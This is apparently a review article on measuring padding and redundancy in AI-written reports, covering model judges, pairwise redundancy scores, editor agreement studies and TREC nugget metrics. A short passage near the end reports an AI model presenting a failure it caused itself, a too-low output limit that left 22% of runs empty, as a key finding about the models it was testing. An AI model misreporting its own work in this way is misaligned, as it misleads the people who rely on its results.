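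In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of claims and an instruction, such as to summarise an article, and measured whether the output stayed within the list. When the model had to choose which claims to use, they scored only precision, so a summary of the least important claims would get full marks. The researchers note that an evaluator has to measure separately how well the text follows the instruction.

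One way to account for the reader's purpose is to turn the question into a statement and test whether a passage entails it. For the bread answer, the statement could be "This passage explains why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator." The sentences about the tomb and the power cut should both fail. But either of the two useful sentences might also fail if the evaluator tests it on its own, because one defines staling, the other states that cold speeds it up, and the explanation needs both. Testing whole paragraphs reduces this problem but lets several useless sentences pass along with a useful one.

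The trick that Ramprasad and Wallace used would also work on this test. A paragraph that opens with "The following explains why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator" comes close to asserting the statement under test, whatever else it contains. A stricter test would use the answer itself as the statement, "Cold makes the starch in bread crystallise faster", which no announcement can entail. But the evaluator has to know the answer already to write that statement.

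## Can model judges see padding in a long report?

A model judge can read a whole report together with the question, so it could detect a digression or a repeated argument without a list of nuggets or a correct answer to check against. Much depends on what the evaluator asks for, because a judge that has to give one overall score may score a report higher for its length and headings.

### The repeated list

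*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test of whether model judges notice padding. The researchers took 23 model answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. A five-item list, for example, became a ten-item list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

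GPT-4's result is limited evidence that it can detect padding, because a judge passed even if it called the two answers equally good. The repeated items were also close together, whereas in a long report the two versions of an argument might be ten pages apart.

These judges are long out of date, and later tests have had mixed results. In the ConCISE experiment, a GPT model did worse than chance at picking the more concise answer. But when Mahmoud and colleagues had judges rate conciseness, a model's scores fell sharply after training made its answers longer.

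### Agreement with experts on long documents

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer texts. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has two datasets of research reports and one each of scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, and each dataset has human judgements, mostly by people with relevant expertise. Except for the chains of reasoning, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and the people agree about which text is better.

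The researchers tested seven models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each judged the texts on their own, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both where these were available. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, had an average accuracy of 0.67, and the average over all combinations was 0.56.

The table shows how a rubric changed accuracy on two of the datasets. The research reports are 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench, a collection of difficult research questions. The surveys cover 41 topics in computer science, and experts ranked four surveys on each topic by accuracy, coverage and depth.

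| Judge | Research reports, no rubric | Research reports, rubric | Survey content, no rubric | Survey content, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

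A rubric made every judge more accurate on the research reports but less accurate on survey content, so an evaluator can't assume a rubric will help, even for documents that look similar.

Ties can lower these figures, because a judge that gives two reports the same score is marked wrong if the experts preferred one of them. A judge that called half the pairs ties and guessed the rest would score about 0.25. The researchers also count a missing verdict as an error, for example when the text is too long for the judge. But ties don't fully explain GPT-5.2's 0.20 on survey content. With the rubric, GPT-5.2's rank correlation with the experts fell from −0.07 to −0.34, so it tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order from theirs.

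Swapping the order of two texts also changed some judges' verdicts. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs of medical reviews, and Kimi-K2.6 on 23.3%. An evaluator should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

LongJudgeBench doesn't test for padding separately. Experts scored the DeepResearch Bench reports for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. In the other set of research reports, conciseness was only one part of a mark for presentation. A judge could therefore agree with the experts that a padded report is worse because of some other fault, not the padding. Four of the stronger judges became less accurate on longer texts in three of the datasets, but not in creative writing or medical reviews, so length alone didn't explain the errors.

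One case does involve padding. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The response, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the program's general syntax and other software at length but gave only a few sentences to the problem of orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges can mistake a large amount of material for a real answer. That is plausible, but a gap between the two scores on one response is weak evidence, because a judge that gives nearly every report a 9 might still rank them correctly.

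### Errors that look like depth

Judges do tend to bunch their scores. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, found that models scoring research reports one at a time most often gave them 80 or 85 out of 100. This produced many ties. Comparing two reports directly worked much better:

| Judge | Accuracy when scoring reports separately | Accuracy when comparing two reports |
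|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Instruct) | 52.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.6% | 80.0% |

Reward models did worse than the stronger language models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in several of the training experiments on length, chose the better report in 68.1% of pairs, compared with 91.9% for GPT-4.1.

The benchmark has 331 groups, each with two to four reports that answer the same question. Language models first scored the reports using rubrics, and annotators who had or were studying for a PhD checked the resulting order. The researchers kept only groups whose reports were within 10% of each other in length, not counting web addresses.

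This rule stops judges from choosing the longer report just for its length, but it also removes a common form of padding from the test. Two reports with the same content would never appear together if one were twice as long. A padded report can be included only if it has less content than the reports it is compared with.

To find out why judges failed, the researchers sorted 52 wrong judgements by three models.

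| Type of error | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on features outside the rubric | 33 | 63.5% |
| Lacked knowledge about the subject | 4 | 7.7% |
| Overlooked missing or invented sources | 4 | 7.7% |
| Mistook structure or length for depth | 4 | 7.7% |
| Other (no reasoning given) | 7 | 13.5% |

The figure for structure and length is based on four judgements, from 20 difficult cases that the researchers picked by hand. When a language model sorted all the wrong judgements by the same three judges, it put 5.5% of them in this category. Neither figure shows that padding rarely fools judges, because the benchmark had already excluded most large differences in length.

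The researchers illustrate this error with two reports on how Streamable HTTP, a communication method from Anthropic, works in practice. One was 6.2 kilobytes and cited the official specification. The other was 27 kilobytes, with diagrams, code and performance figures from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the long report, citing its diagrams, figures, code and clearer headings. The paper contradicts itself about which report the rubric favoured, but the judge's choice was an error only if the rubric favoured the short one. The paper also doesn't explain why a fourfold difference in length was allowed despite the 10% limit.

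Another report had no references but gave precise-looking details, including a "60.82% power reduction". Gemini 2.5 Flash praised it for being specific, even though it noted in its reasoning that the citations might not be real. Length matching can't remove this kind of surface completeness, because an invented figure takes up no more room than a real one.

The largest category is harder to interpret. In one example, the question was whether small language models improve more through reinforcement learning or distillation (learning from a larger model's outputs). The rubric gave a third of its weight to reasons distillation works better. All three judges preferred a report with recent references and benchmark results to one that gave those reasons.

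The judges may have overvalued impressive detail, but their assessments of what mattered may also have been defensible, since they had not seen the rubric. The winning report earned only 10 of the 18 available points, and its 21 references repeatedly cited the same two sources. The rubric also awarded points for the presence of content, so a judge that detected padding could disagree with the rubric and be marked wrong.

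### Asking about verbosity or relevance

An evaluator can also ask a model directly for a verbosity score, as *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* does with the 0-to-4 scale described earlier. In that experiment, GPT-OSS-20B rated the verbosity of chat answers that people had already rated. After each round, it generated an explanation of how it had scored them, and Claude Opus 4.6 used the explanation to revise the instructions.

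In one run, the judge gave a 4 to answers that people had rated 2. According to its explanation, it had "leaned heavily on the raw length" and treated anything over three sentences as a 3 or 4. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model works, and the study found no consistent sign that models have special access to their own decision processes. The judge was also following instructions to count length first and to score several paragraphs or a long list as a 3, which partly explains its high scores.

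Claude then rewrote the instructions so that the judge checked whether each paragraph added something new and useful. The judge's scores moved closer to the human ratings, but it still sometimes marked long, useful answers as padded. In a later revision, Claude allowed a 3 or 4 only if the judge identified sentences that repeated earlier information. New information no longer counted as verbosity, no matter how much of it there was.

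Under that rule, the sentence about the tomb of Eurysaces would not lower the bread answer's score, because it repeats nothing. The change was a reasonable way to match the human ratings, since nearly all the ratings in the worked example were 1 or 2. But when people rarely report padding, a judge can match their ratings closely just by rarely reporting it too.

Judges need to be asked about relevance separately. *CogGen* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores research reports on relevance, which means leaving out distracting details and matching what the user wanted. The judge compares each report with a reference report, and a score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. The table gives relevance scores for two report-writing systems on 20 questions, using Gemini Deep Research's reports as the reference.

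| Judge | CogGen | WriteHere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 0.527 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.550 | 0.526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.533 | 0.547 |

The differences are small, and which system scores better depends on the judge. The researchers also had a person compare reports, but only for depth, use of visuals and overall quality, so the human results can't show which judge was right about relevance.

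While CogGen writes a report, one of its models reviews the full draft and proposes changes to the outline. In a report on the safest and cleanest sources of energy, this reviewer found that an early section drew the same general conclusions as the last chapter, so the system cut those conclusions from the early section and kept the data. Tian and colleagues examined all the revisions of this kind and found none harmful. This suggests that a model can find redundancy across distant sections when that is part of its task, though it doesn't show how much the reviewer missed.

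### Comparing paragraphs in pairs

Giving the judge a smaller task may help, since models are poor at finding the passages that editors mark as "slop" in a complete text. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) splits a report into paragraphs and has GPT-4o compare them two at a time. A pair scores 4 if the paragraphs share no viewpoints, examples or expressions, 3 for one or two minor repetitions, and 0 if almost everything is repeated. GPT-4o is told to count paraphrased arguments as repetition, but not a paragraph that extends an earlier one or uses the same example to explain something else.

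If $s_{ij}$ is the score for paragraphs $i$ and $j$ in a report of $k$ paragraphs, the report's score is the average over all pairs:

$$\text{pair average} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

The researchers applied this to 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. GPT-4o also read each report as a whole and rated its clarity on a scale whose top mark requires text with no redundancy.

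| System | Average tokens | Pair average (4 = no repetition) | Clarity of whole report (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 | 3.50 |

Gemini's reports were the most repetitive according to the pair comparisons, yet they had the highest rating for clarity. Clarity also covers fluency and style, so the high rating doesn't prove that the judges missed the repetition. But it fits the researchers' view that judges often miss repetition when they read a complete report.

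To check the method, three experts scored 120 reports. The judge's redundancy scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.31 points. That is a large error when the four systems are only 0.56 points apart, although averaging over 100 reports would reduce the random part of it. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on those same 120 reports. In a separate test, the judge's quality and redundancy scores put three reports in exactly the experts' order 61% of the time, versus 17% for random guessing. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show how much the redundancy scores contributed.

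### How averaging hides repetition

The pair average has a mathematical weakness. A report of 20 paragraphs has $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs. Suppose that one paragraph is an exact copy of another, and all the other pairs score a perfect 4. The average is then

$$\frac{189 \times 4 + 0}{190} = 3.98$$

A score that counts each paragraph's worst match would show the copy more clearly. For every paragraph after the first, the evaluator takes the lowest score it gets against any earlier paragraph. The first paragraph has nothing to repeat, so it gets a 4:

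$$\text{worst-match average} = \frac{1}{k}\left(4 + \sum_{i=2}^{k}\min_{j<i} s_{ij}\right)$$

In the same example, 19 paragraphs score 4 and the copy scores 0, so the average is 3.80. The table compares the two measures on invented reports in which each pair is either identical (0) or completely independent (4).

| Report | Paragraphs | Pairs | Pair average | Worst-match average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
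| One paragraph copied once | 20 | 190 | 3.98 | 3.80 |
| Ten paragraphs, each appearing twice | 20 | 190 | 3.79 | 2.00 |
| Ten copies of one paragraph, plus ten others | 20 | 190 | 3.05 | 2.20 |
| Thirty paragraphs, each appearing twice | 60 | 1,770 | 3.93 | 2.00 |

Half of the report with ten repeated paragraphs is redundant, but its pair average of 3.79 is higher than that of Perplexity's real reports. The report with thirty repeated paragraphs is just as redundant, and its pair average is 3.93. The worst-match average depends only on the share of paragraphs that are copies, so it gives both reports 2.00.

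The real reports probably lost many of their points because paragraphs on the same subject overlap slightly. If half the pairs score 3 and the rest score 4, the average is 3.5, close to the results for OpenAI and Qwen. A report that keeps to a narrow question could therefore score lower than one that wanders.

Fan and colleagues compared at most 30 pairs of paragraphs per report, leaving out the first and last paragraphs, where some repetition is acceptable. In a report of 20 paragraphs, 18 remain, which make 153 pairs. If one of those pairs is copied and the 30 are chosen at random, there is only about a one-in-five chance that they include it. The report scores 3.87 if they do and a perfect 4 if they don't.

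The worst-match average is sensitive to judge errors, because a single false match can make a paragraph look repetitive. Suppose the judge wrongly scores 2% of unrelated pairs as 1 instead of 4. The pair average of a report with no repetition falls only from 4 to 3.94. But the last paragraph of a 20-paragraph report has 19 chances of a false match, so the probability of at least one is 32%. In a 60-paragraph report, it is 70%. An evaluator would need to check the flagged pairs again or have a person read them.

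Both measures can miss a paragraph that repeats material from several earlier ones. If a paragraph consists of one sentence from each of four earlier paragraphs, the judge may find only a minor overlap in each pair and score all four pairs 3. The paragraph's worst match is then 3, even though it tells the reader nothing new. To catch this, the judge has to compare the paragraph with all the earlier text at once.

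Comparing paragraphs in pairs also takes much more compute as reports get longer, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the report's length. A report with 60 paragraphs needs about nine times as many comparisons as one with 20. Each comparison also repeats the judge's instructions, which are more than a thousand words long in the version by Fan and colleagues.

The worst-match average can require far fewer comparisons because it needs only each paragraph's closest match. As with entailment checks, embeddings could narrow the search. If they selected the three most similar earlier paragraphs for each paragraph, the judge would make at most 60 comparisons for a 20-paragraph report and 180 for a 60-paragraph one. It would miss any repetition outside those selections. The pair average can't use this shortcut because averaging only the most similar pairs would measure something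 else.

Neither measure detects irrelevant text, and both can reward it. A paragraph about Roman tombs would score 4 against every other paragraph in a report on stale bread. Adding 20 different irrelevant paragraphs to the report with one copy would raise its pair average from 3.98 to 3.99 and its worst-match average from 3.80 to 3.90. The evaluator therefore also has to ask the judge whether each paragraph helps answer the question, which takes only one more call per paragraph.

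## What do human readers find, and do they agree?

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its scores with people's, which only works if the people agree with each other. Shaib and colleagues measured how much professional copy-editors agree about "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from a language model. Padding is a large part of what people mean by slop, but the word also covers false statements and awkward style.

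### Defining slop

The researchers first asked 19 people to define the word. Eleven worked in natural language processing or writing, and the rest in machine learning, engineering, linguistics or philosophy. One wrote that the word best suits published text that "wastes a reader's time" and should have been heavily edited first. After sorting the definitions and discussing a trial run with the editors, the researchers settled on seven labels.

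| Theme | Label | Meaning | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Density | Many words, little information | 5 |
| Usefulness | Relevance | Doesn't serve the question or context | 9 |
| Accuracy | Factuality | False, invented or misleading | 7 |
| Accuracy | Bias | One-sided, or lacking a point of view where the text needs one | 2 |
| Style | Structure | Repetitive or formulaic | 7 for repetition, 2 for formulas |
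| Style | Coherence | Hard to follow | 6 |
| Style | Tone | Wordy, unnatural, full of jargon or in the wrong voice | 5 for wordiness, 1 to 4 for the others |

Relevance came up most often. The editors' guide illustrates it with a reply to "How can I improve my marathon time?" that praises running for its effects on mood and weight.

Padding is hard to label consistently because it can count as a fault of density, relevance, structure or tone. In the bread answer, the sentence beginning "In a cold fridge, in other words" repeats earlier content, which is a structure fault, and adds words without information, which is a density fault. An editor who found it wordy might choose tone. Two editors could therefore agree that the sentence should be cut but record different faults.

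### How far the editors agreed

In a pilot, five editors each marked the same 10 articles and 10 short answers, then met to compare their work. Most of their disagreements were about terminology, or about whether to mark every fault or only the worst ones.

Three of the editors, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, went on to the main study. Each read 71 news articles and 41 answers, and all three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could measure agreement. Journalists wrote some of the articles, and Claude, GPT-4o or o1-pro wrote the others, sometimes with instructions to avoid the obvious signs of AI writing. Articles averaged 871 words and took an editor 10 to 15 minutes each, while a 55-word answer took 4 to 7 minutes. The editor first decided whether the whole text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each passage one or more labels.

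| Editors | Overlap of highlighted passages | Kappa for "is this slop?" | AC1 for "is this slop?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The researchers attribute the low kappas to slop being uncommon, but the editors labeled 34% of the articles as slop on average, which is not especially rare. Two people who each applied that label to a random 34% of the articles would agree on 55% of all the articles. If all three editors used the label at that rate, the three pairs' kappas correspond to agreement on about 48%, 68% and 58% of the articles, and only one pair did clearly better than chance.

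Overlap measures how much of one editor's highlighted text another editor also highlighted, and it looks far better. But the calculation gives a perfect 1 to any text in which neither editor marked anything, and the researchers applied it paragraph by paragraph. Suppose an article has 20 paragraphs, and neither editor marks 15 of them. If the overlap in the other five averages only 0.2, the article still scores

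$$\frac{15 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.2}{20} = 0.80$$

Editors 1 and 2 highlighted the least, at roughly 125 and 50 words per article, compared with about 220 for Editor 3. They probably left many paragraphs unmarked, which may be why the pair with the highest overlap also had the worst agreement on verdicts.

The editors did sometimes agree about specific padding. All three marked as irrelevant a passage about Roman physicians treating injured gladiators, and Renaissance surgeons after them. All three also marked an article that twice mentioned a "secret code" printed near the sell-by date. An editor would probably mark the tomb of Eurysaces as padding too.

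Agreement on the labels was poor:

| Label | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Relevance | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Structure | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Tone | −0.11 | 0.20 |

Density looks twice as reliable as relevance by AC1, but almost equally reliable by kappa. The high AC1 for density depends on Editors 1 and 2, who hardly ever used the label and so had the AC1 of 0.94 mentioned earlier. Whether a text was labeled as having a density problem depended mostly on whether Editor 3 had read it. In each pair that included Editor 3, at least one editor used the label on about half of the shared texts, and AC1 fell to 0.23 and 0.30.

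Across all the texts, the number of passages the editors marked as faulty had a correlation of 0.63 with their verdicts. Relevance was the strongest predictor in a regression, with a coefficient of 0.06, but density and tone were so close (0.05 each) that the order means little. The useful predictors depended on the kind of text. In news articles they included density, relevance and tone. In short answers, which have little room for padding at 55 words, the strongest were factual errors and structural problems.

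### Models and metrics against the editors

Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to three language models and asked for a verdict on each text.

| Reader | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa with editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Editors | 34% | – | – | – |

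When GPT-5 called a text slop, the editors agreed 38% of the time. They called 34% of all the texts slop, so GPT-5's verdict was almost no help in finding those texts.

GPT-5 also did badly at finding the faulty passages. The paper's results table gives it a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.11, but the accompanying text gives 0.08 and 0.12. The table is the better source because it lists all the set-ups together, and o3-mini had similar scores in a separate comparison. Either way, GPT-5 missed almost nine-tenths of what the editors had highlighted. Adding up to five examples to the prompt barely changed the table's figures. A small Qwen model that the researchers trained on editors' marks reached a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 in the table, though the text gives its recall as 0.22.

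The wording of the task made a large difference. In another test, where GPT-5 looked for one kind of fault at a time, it went from flagging too little to flagging almost everything.

| Label | Articles in which editors marked it | Articles in which GPT-5 marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 32% | 100% |
| Relevance | 27% | 91% |
| Structure | 55% | 68% |
| Tone | 56% | 77% |

GPT-5 may have quoted some passages only to approve of them, since the most common phrases in its explanations included "the article stays focused" and "no clear factual inaccuracies". Counting the quoted passages without reading the explanations would give a misleading total of complaints.

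Conventional text metrics did somewhat better than chance. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict the editors' verdicts from measures such as compression, predictability, length and reading difficulty. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the share of slop in the data for a random one. The model scored 0.52 on news and 0.55 on short answers, compared with 0.25 and 0.27 for random ranking. A reward model for writing quality had a correlation of only 0.25 with the verdicts on news but 0.48 with the number of highlighted passages. It seems to have tracked how many faults a text had better than whether the editors judged it to be slop.

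These results don't show that the models are worse than another human editor would be. The average kappa between the editors was only 0.07, and a model can't reliably agree with three people who disagree with each other. A fairer test would score models only on passages that at least two editors marked, and compare each model with an editor left out of that group.

### Readers of newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) tested 18 newer models in *SlopBench*, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 112 everyday tasks such as writing emails and essays. Their program counted surface signs of slop, including text beyond the requested length, repeated openings and stock phrases. They then compared its ranking of the models with votes from website visitors, who saw two outputs without the models' names and chose the sloppier one or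 marked both.

The votes neither confirmed nor contradicted the ranking. Each model had only 142 to 181 recorded comparisons, and with 160 comparisons, chance alone can move a win rate by about eight percentage points either way. Visitors marked both outputs in about a quarter of the votes. Many vote records didn't include which outputs the visitor had seen, so the researchers couldn't find out what had bothered people.

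More votes could have made the combined ranking more precise and still left it a poor guide to what a particular reader wants. Roongta and colleagues cite work by Garbacea and colleagues, who estimated separate rankings for 115 voters on a site that compares chatbots. On average, a voter's own ranking had a correlation of 0.04 with the combined one. A different method of estimating the individual rankings gave 0.43, so part of the mismatch comes from the method.

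In scientific papers, by contrast, patterns that a program can detect seem to match expert opinion. *Science or Slop?* (2026) uses recurring defects across a paper to estimate the probability that AI wrote it. Among papers written by people, those with a lower estimated probability tended to get higher ratings from human reviewers, for soundness and contribution as well as presentation. This is a correlation, and careless researchers might produce both weak science and repetitive prose, so removing the repetition would not necessarily improve the paper.

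The research group Epoch AI grades models by the standard it applies to its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They also write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

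Two of the failures involve poor choices about what to include. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 packed too much information into a chart for it to communicate well, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader checking that text for redundancy or relevance might find nothing wrong, because it is on topic and doesn't repeat anything. The reader would have to know how the experiment worked to see that the result is not evidence about the models.

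Newer versions still had the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard. On research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. A model that can't tell which findings matter will tend to include too many, and it won't penalize the excess when it acts as a judge.

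These tasks show whether an output is good enough to use, but they don't measure padding. The 65% average combines easy and hard rubric items. Epoch's report doesn't break scores down into missing content, mistakes and excess, so an evaluator who wants to know how much of a report is filler still has to mark the filler.

### Designing an audit

Readers need to know whom the text is for and what that person will do with it. The editors' guide told them to judge an article that came without a question by its "internal relevance", which left them to decide what its audience would want. This may be one reason they agreed so little about relevance. Hu and colleagues' annotators had a specific technical question and an accepted answer to compare with, and they reached a kappa of 0.84 on over-answering. The studies differ in many other ways, so a stated purpose may not explain the better agreement.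 But stating the purpose takes only one sentence, and without it two readers may judge the same text by different needs.

A rating scale can measure whether work is fit for use. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that someone could use the work as it was. Models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks in late 2025, but their chance of a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. The top models in Epoch's evaluation also scored 65%, yet all of their work needed revision. The two figures are barely comparable, because the first is a share of usable outputs and the second is a share of rubric items.

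An audit should also ask readers to mark passages before they give a verdict. Shaib and colleagues asked for the verdict first, so an editor who had just called a text slop may have looked harder for faults to justify the decision. That could account for some of the correlation between verdicts and highlighted passages. Marking first also has a risk, since a reader who has found ten small faults may condemn a text that serves its purpose well. Nobody in these studies compared the two orders. The stronger reason for marking first is that another reader can examine a highlighted sentence and say whether it should stay, but can do little with a bare "yes, this is slop".

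Annotators need to mark both a redundant sentence and the earlier passage it repeats, as they are asked to do in Scarecrow, the labelling scheme that Dou and colleagues developed for news-style paragraphs. A second reader can then check the claim quickly and see how far apart the two passages are.

Practice rounds help readers use the same terms. In the pilot, editors disagreed about what "fluency" meant and how many faults to mark, and an evaluator can settle both questions in a meeting. But after Shaib and colleagues held three rounds of discussion, agreement on sets of labels was still only 0.34 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with credit for partial matches. They don't give comparable figures from before the discussions, so we can't tell how much the rounds helped. Too much practice could also lead readers to agree for the wrong reason, if they learn a convention such as "never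 mark an introduction" that the intended audience wouldn't accept.

The clearest reason to use several readers is that the editors had different thresholds for marking a passage. Editor 3 highlighted 12.6 passages per news article, compared with 5.9 for Editor 1 and 3.7 for Editor 2. If Editor 3 had read only one model's articles and Editor 2 only another's, the first model could have seemed more than three times as bad even if the texts were equally good. Every reader should therefore read work from every model. The evaluator can then compare the models using one reader's marks at a time, and separately report the passages that two or more readers marked. A passage that only one reader marked may still be padding, especially if only that reader knows the subject.

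Adding readers doesn't remove a prejudice they all share. If people expect AI writing to be padded, they may look for padding once they know that a model wrote the text. Hu and colleagues' engineers knew this, whereas the SlopBench website hid the models' names. Hiding names is easy and worth doing, but it can't stop readers from guessing. Shaib and colleagues defined slop as AI-generated text in their guide, then warned editors that recognising AI authorship doesn't make a text slop. It is unclear how well experienced editors can follow that warning.

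Readers may mark more passages as padding when they think AI wrote a document. To check for this, an evaluator can mix in human-written documents on the same subjects and, after readers finish marking, ask who they think wrote each one. Suppose readers mark 10 passages in the human documents they took for AI writing and 4 in the other human documents. Thinking AI wrote a document may have led them to mark more passages, or the padding may have led them to think AI wrote it. To find out which, the evaluator could give the same document to two groups and tell only one that AI wrote it. If both groups mark equally often, being told that AI wrote the document probably makes little difference.

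### Fatigue and skimming

Most of the evidence on agreement comes from short texts. The editors read an 871-word article at about 58 to 87 words per minute, including marking time. At that pace, a 3,000-word report would take 35 to 50 minutes and a 10,000-word report two to three hours. Each editor in the main study worked about 15 to 22 hours in total, but in pieces of 15 minutes or less, so their results can't show how well someone marks the last section of a long report after two hours of reading.

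Readers may have trouble judging long texts. The online workers in Shen and colleagues' experiment were poor at finding the intruder sentence even in passages of three to eight sentences. In a longer text, a reader also has to remember an argument from page 2 to notice that page 15 repeats it. If tired readers mark less, the end of a report will seem to have less padding than it does. Tired readers could also become impatient and mark useful detail as filler, which would make the end seem more padded than it is.

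An evaluator can find out which of these is happening by planting the same irrelevant paragraph early in some copies of a report and late in others, then comparing how many readers mark it. Repetition needs a separate test because the distance between the two passages matters as well as their position. Breaks would reduce readers' fatigue but could make distant repetition harder to notice. Splitting the report among several readers would hide distant repetition unless one of them also reads the whole report.

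The SlopBench website enforced a minimum reading time, which stops people from voting instantly but doesn't ensure that they read. Shaib and colleagues paid by the hour, which at least removes the financial incentive to rush.

Many busy people skim reports, so preventing skimming entirely would make the audit less realistic. A manager with five minutes may miss an important sentence in the middle of a padded section that a careful editor will find. An evaluator could give a second group the report for as long as its real audience would spend on it, then ask them the question it was supposed to answer. If the editors could answer it and the skimmers can't, the information is there but too hard to find. To learn whether padding is the cause, the evaluator can cut the passages the editors marked and give the shorter version to a new group for the same amount of time.

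## How can an evaluator check for substance?

An evaluator who asks skimming readers what they learned from a report has to know what they should have learned. It therefore helps to list the facts readers need, or the questions they need answered, before scoring the text. The evaluator can also use this list to find what the report leaves out and which passages could be cut.

### Nuggets and the length allowance

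Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot for the 2003 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's yearly set of contests for search and question-answering programs. The pilot had eight sets of answers to 25 questions, such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" An assessor first listed the relevant facts, called nuggets, using all the responses and a definition by the question's author, and marked as vital those that any good definition must contain. For Reeve, the vital nuggets were that he was an actor, had an accident and had treatment, while his autobiography was optional. The assessor then marked which nuggets each response contained.

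Recall was the share of the vital nuggets that appeared in the response. Recall couldn't be the whole score, because a program that returned every document in the collection would get full marks. But measuring precision requires counting all the facts in a response, which assessors found too hard. It isn't obvious, for example, how many facts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".

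Voorhees used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget found, vital or optional, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. If $A$ is the total allowance and $L$ the length of the response, precision is 1 when $L \le A$, and otherwise

$$P = 1 - \frac{L - A}{L} = \frac{A}{L}$$

A response with 6 nuggets has an allowance of 600 characters. If it is 1,500 characters long, its precision is 600/1,500, or 0.4.

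Unlike factual precision, this measure penalises every kind of padding. In the bread answer, the irrelevant mention of the tomb doesn't add to the allowance. The repeated sentence about the cold fridge doesn't either, because assessors mark each nugget only once. The whole answer has 480 characters and two nuggets, so its precision is 0.42. On their own, the two useful sentences have 163 characters and a precision of 1.

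The final score combines precision with recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. The pilot set $\beta$ to 5, which Voorhees calls arbitrary. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports a value of 3 for the following year's contest. The table compares two invented answers to a question with six vital nuggets and no optional ones.

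| Answer | Vital nuggets | Characters | Precision | Recall | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 3 | Score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Long | 6 | 1,500 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

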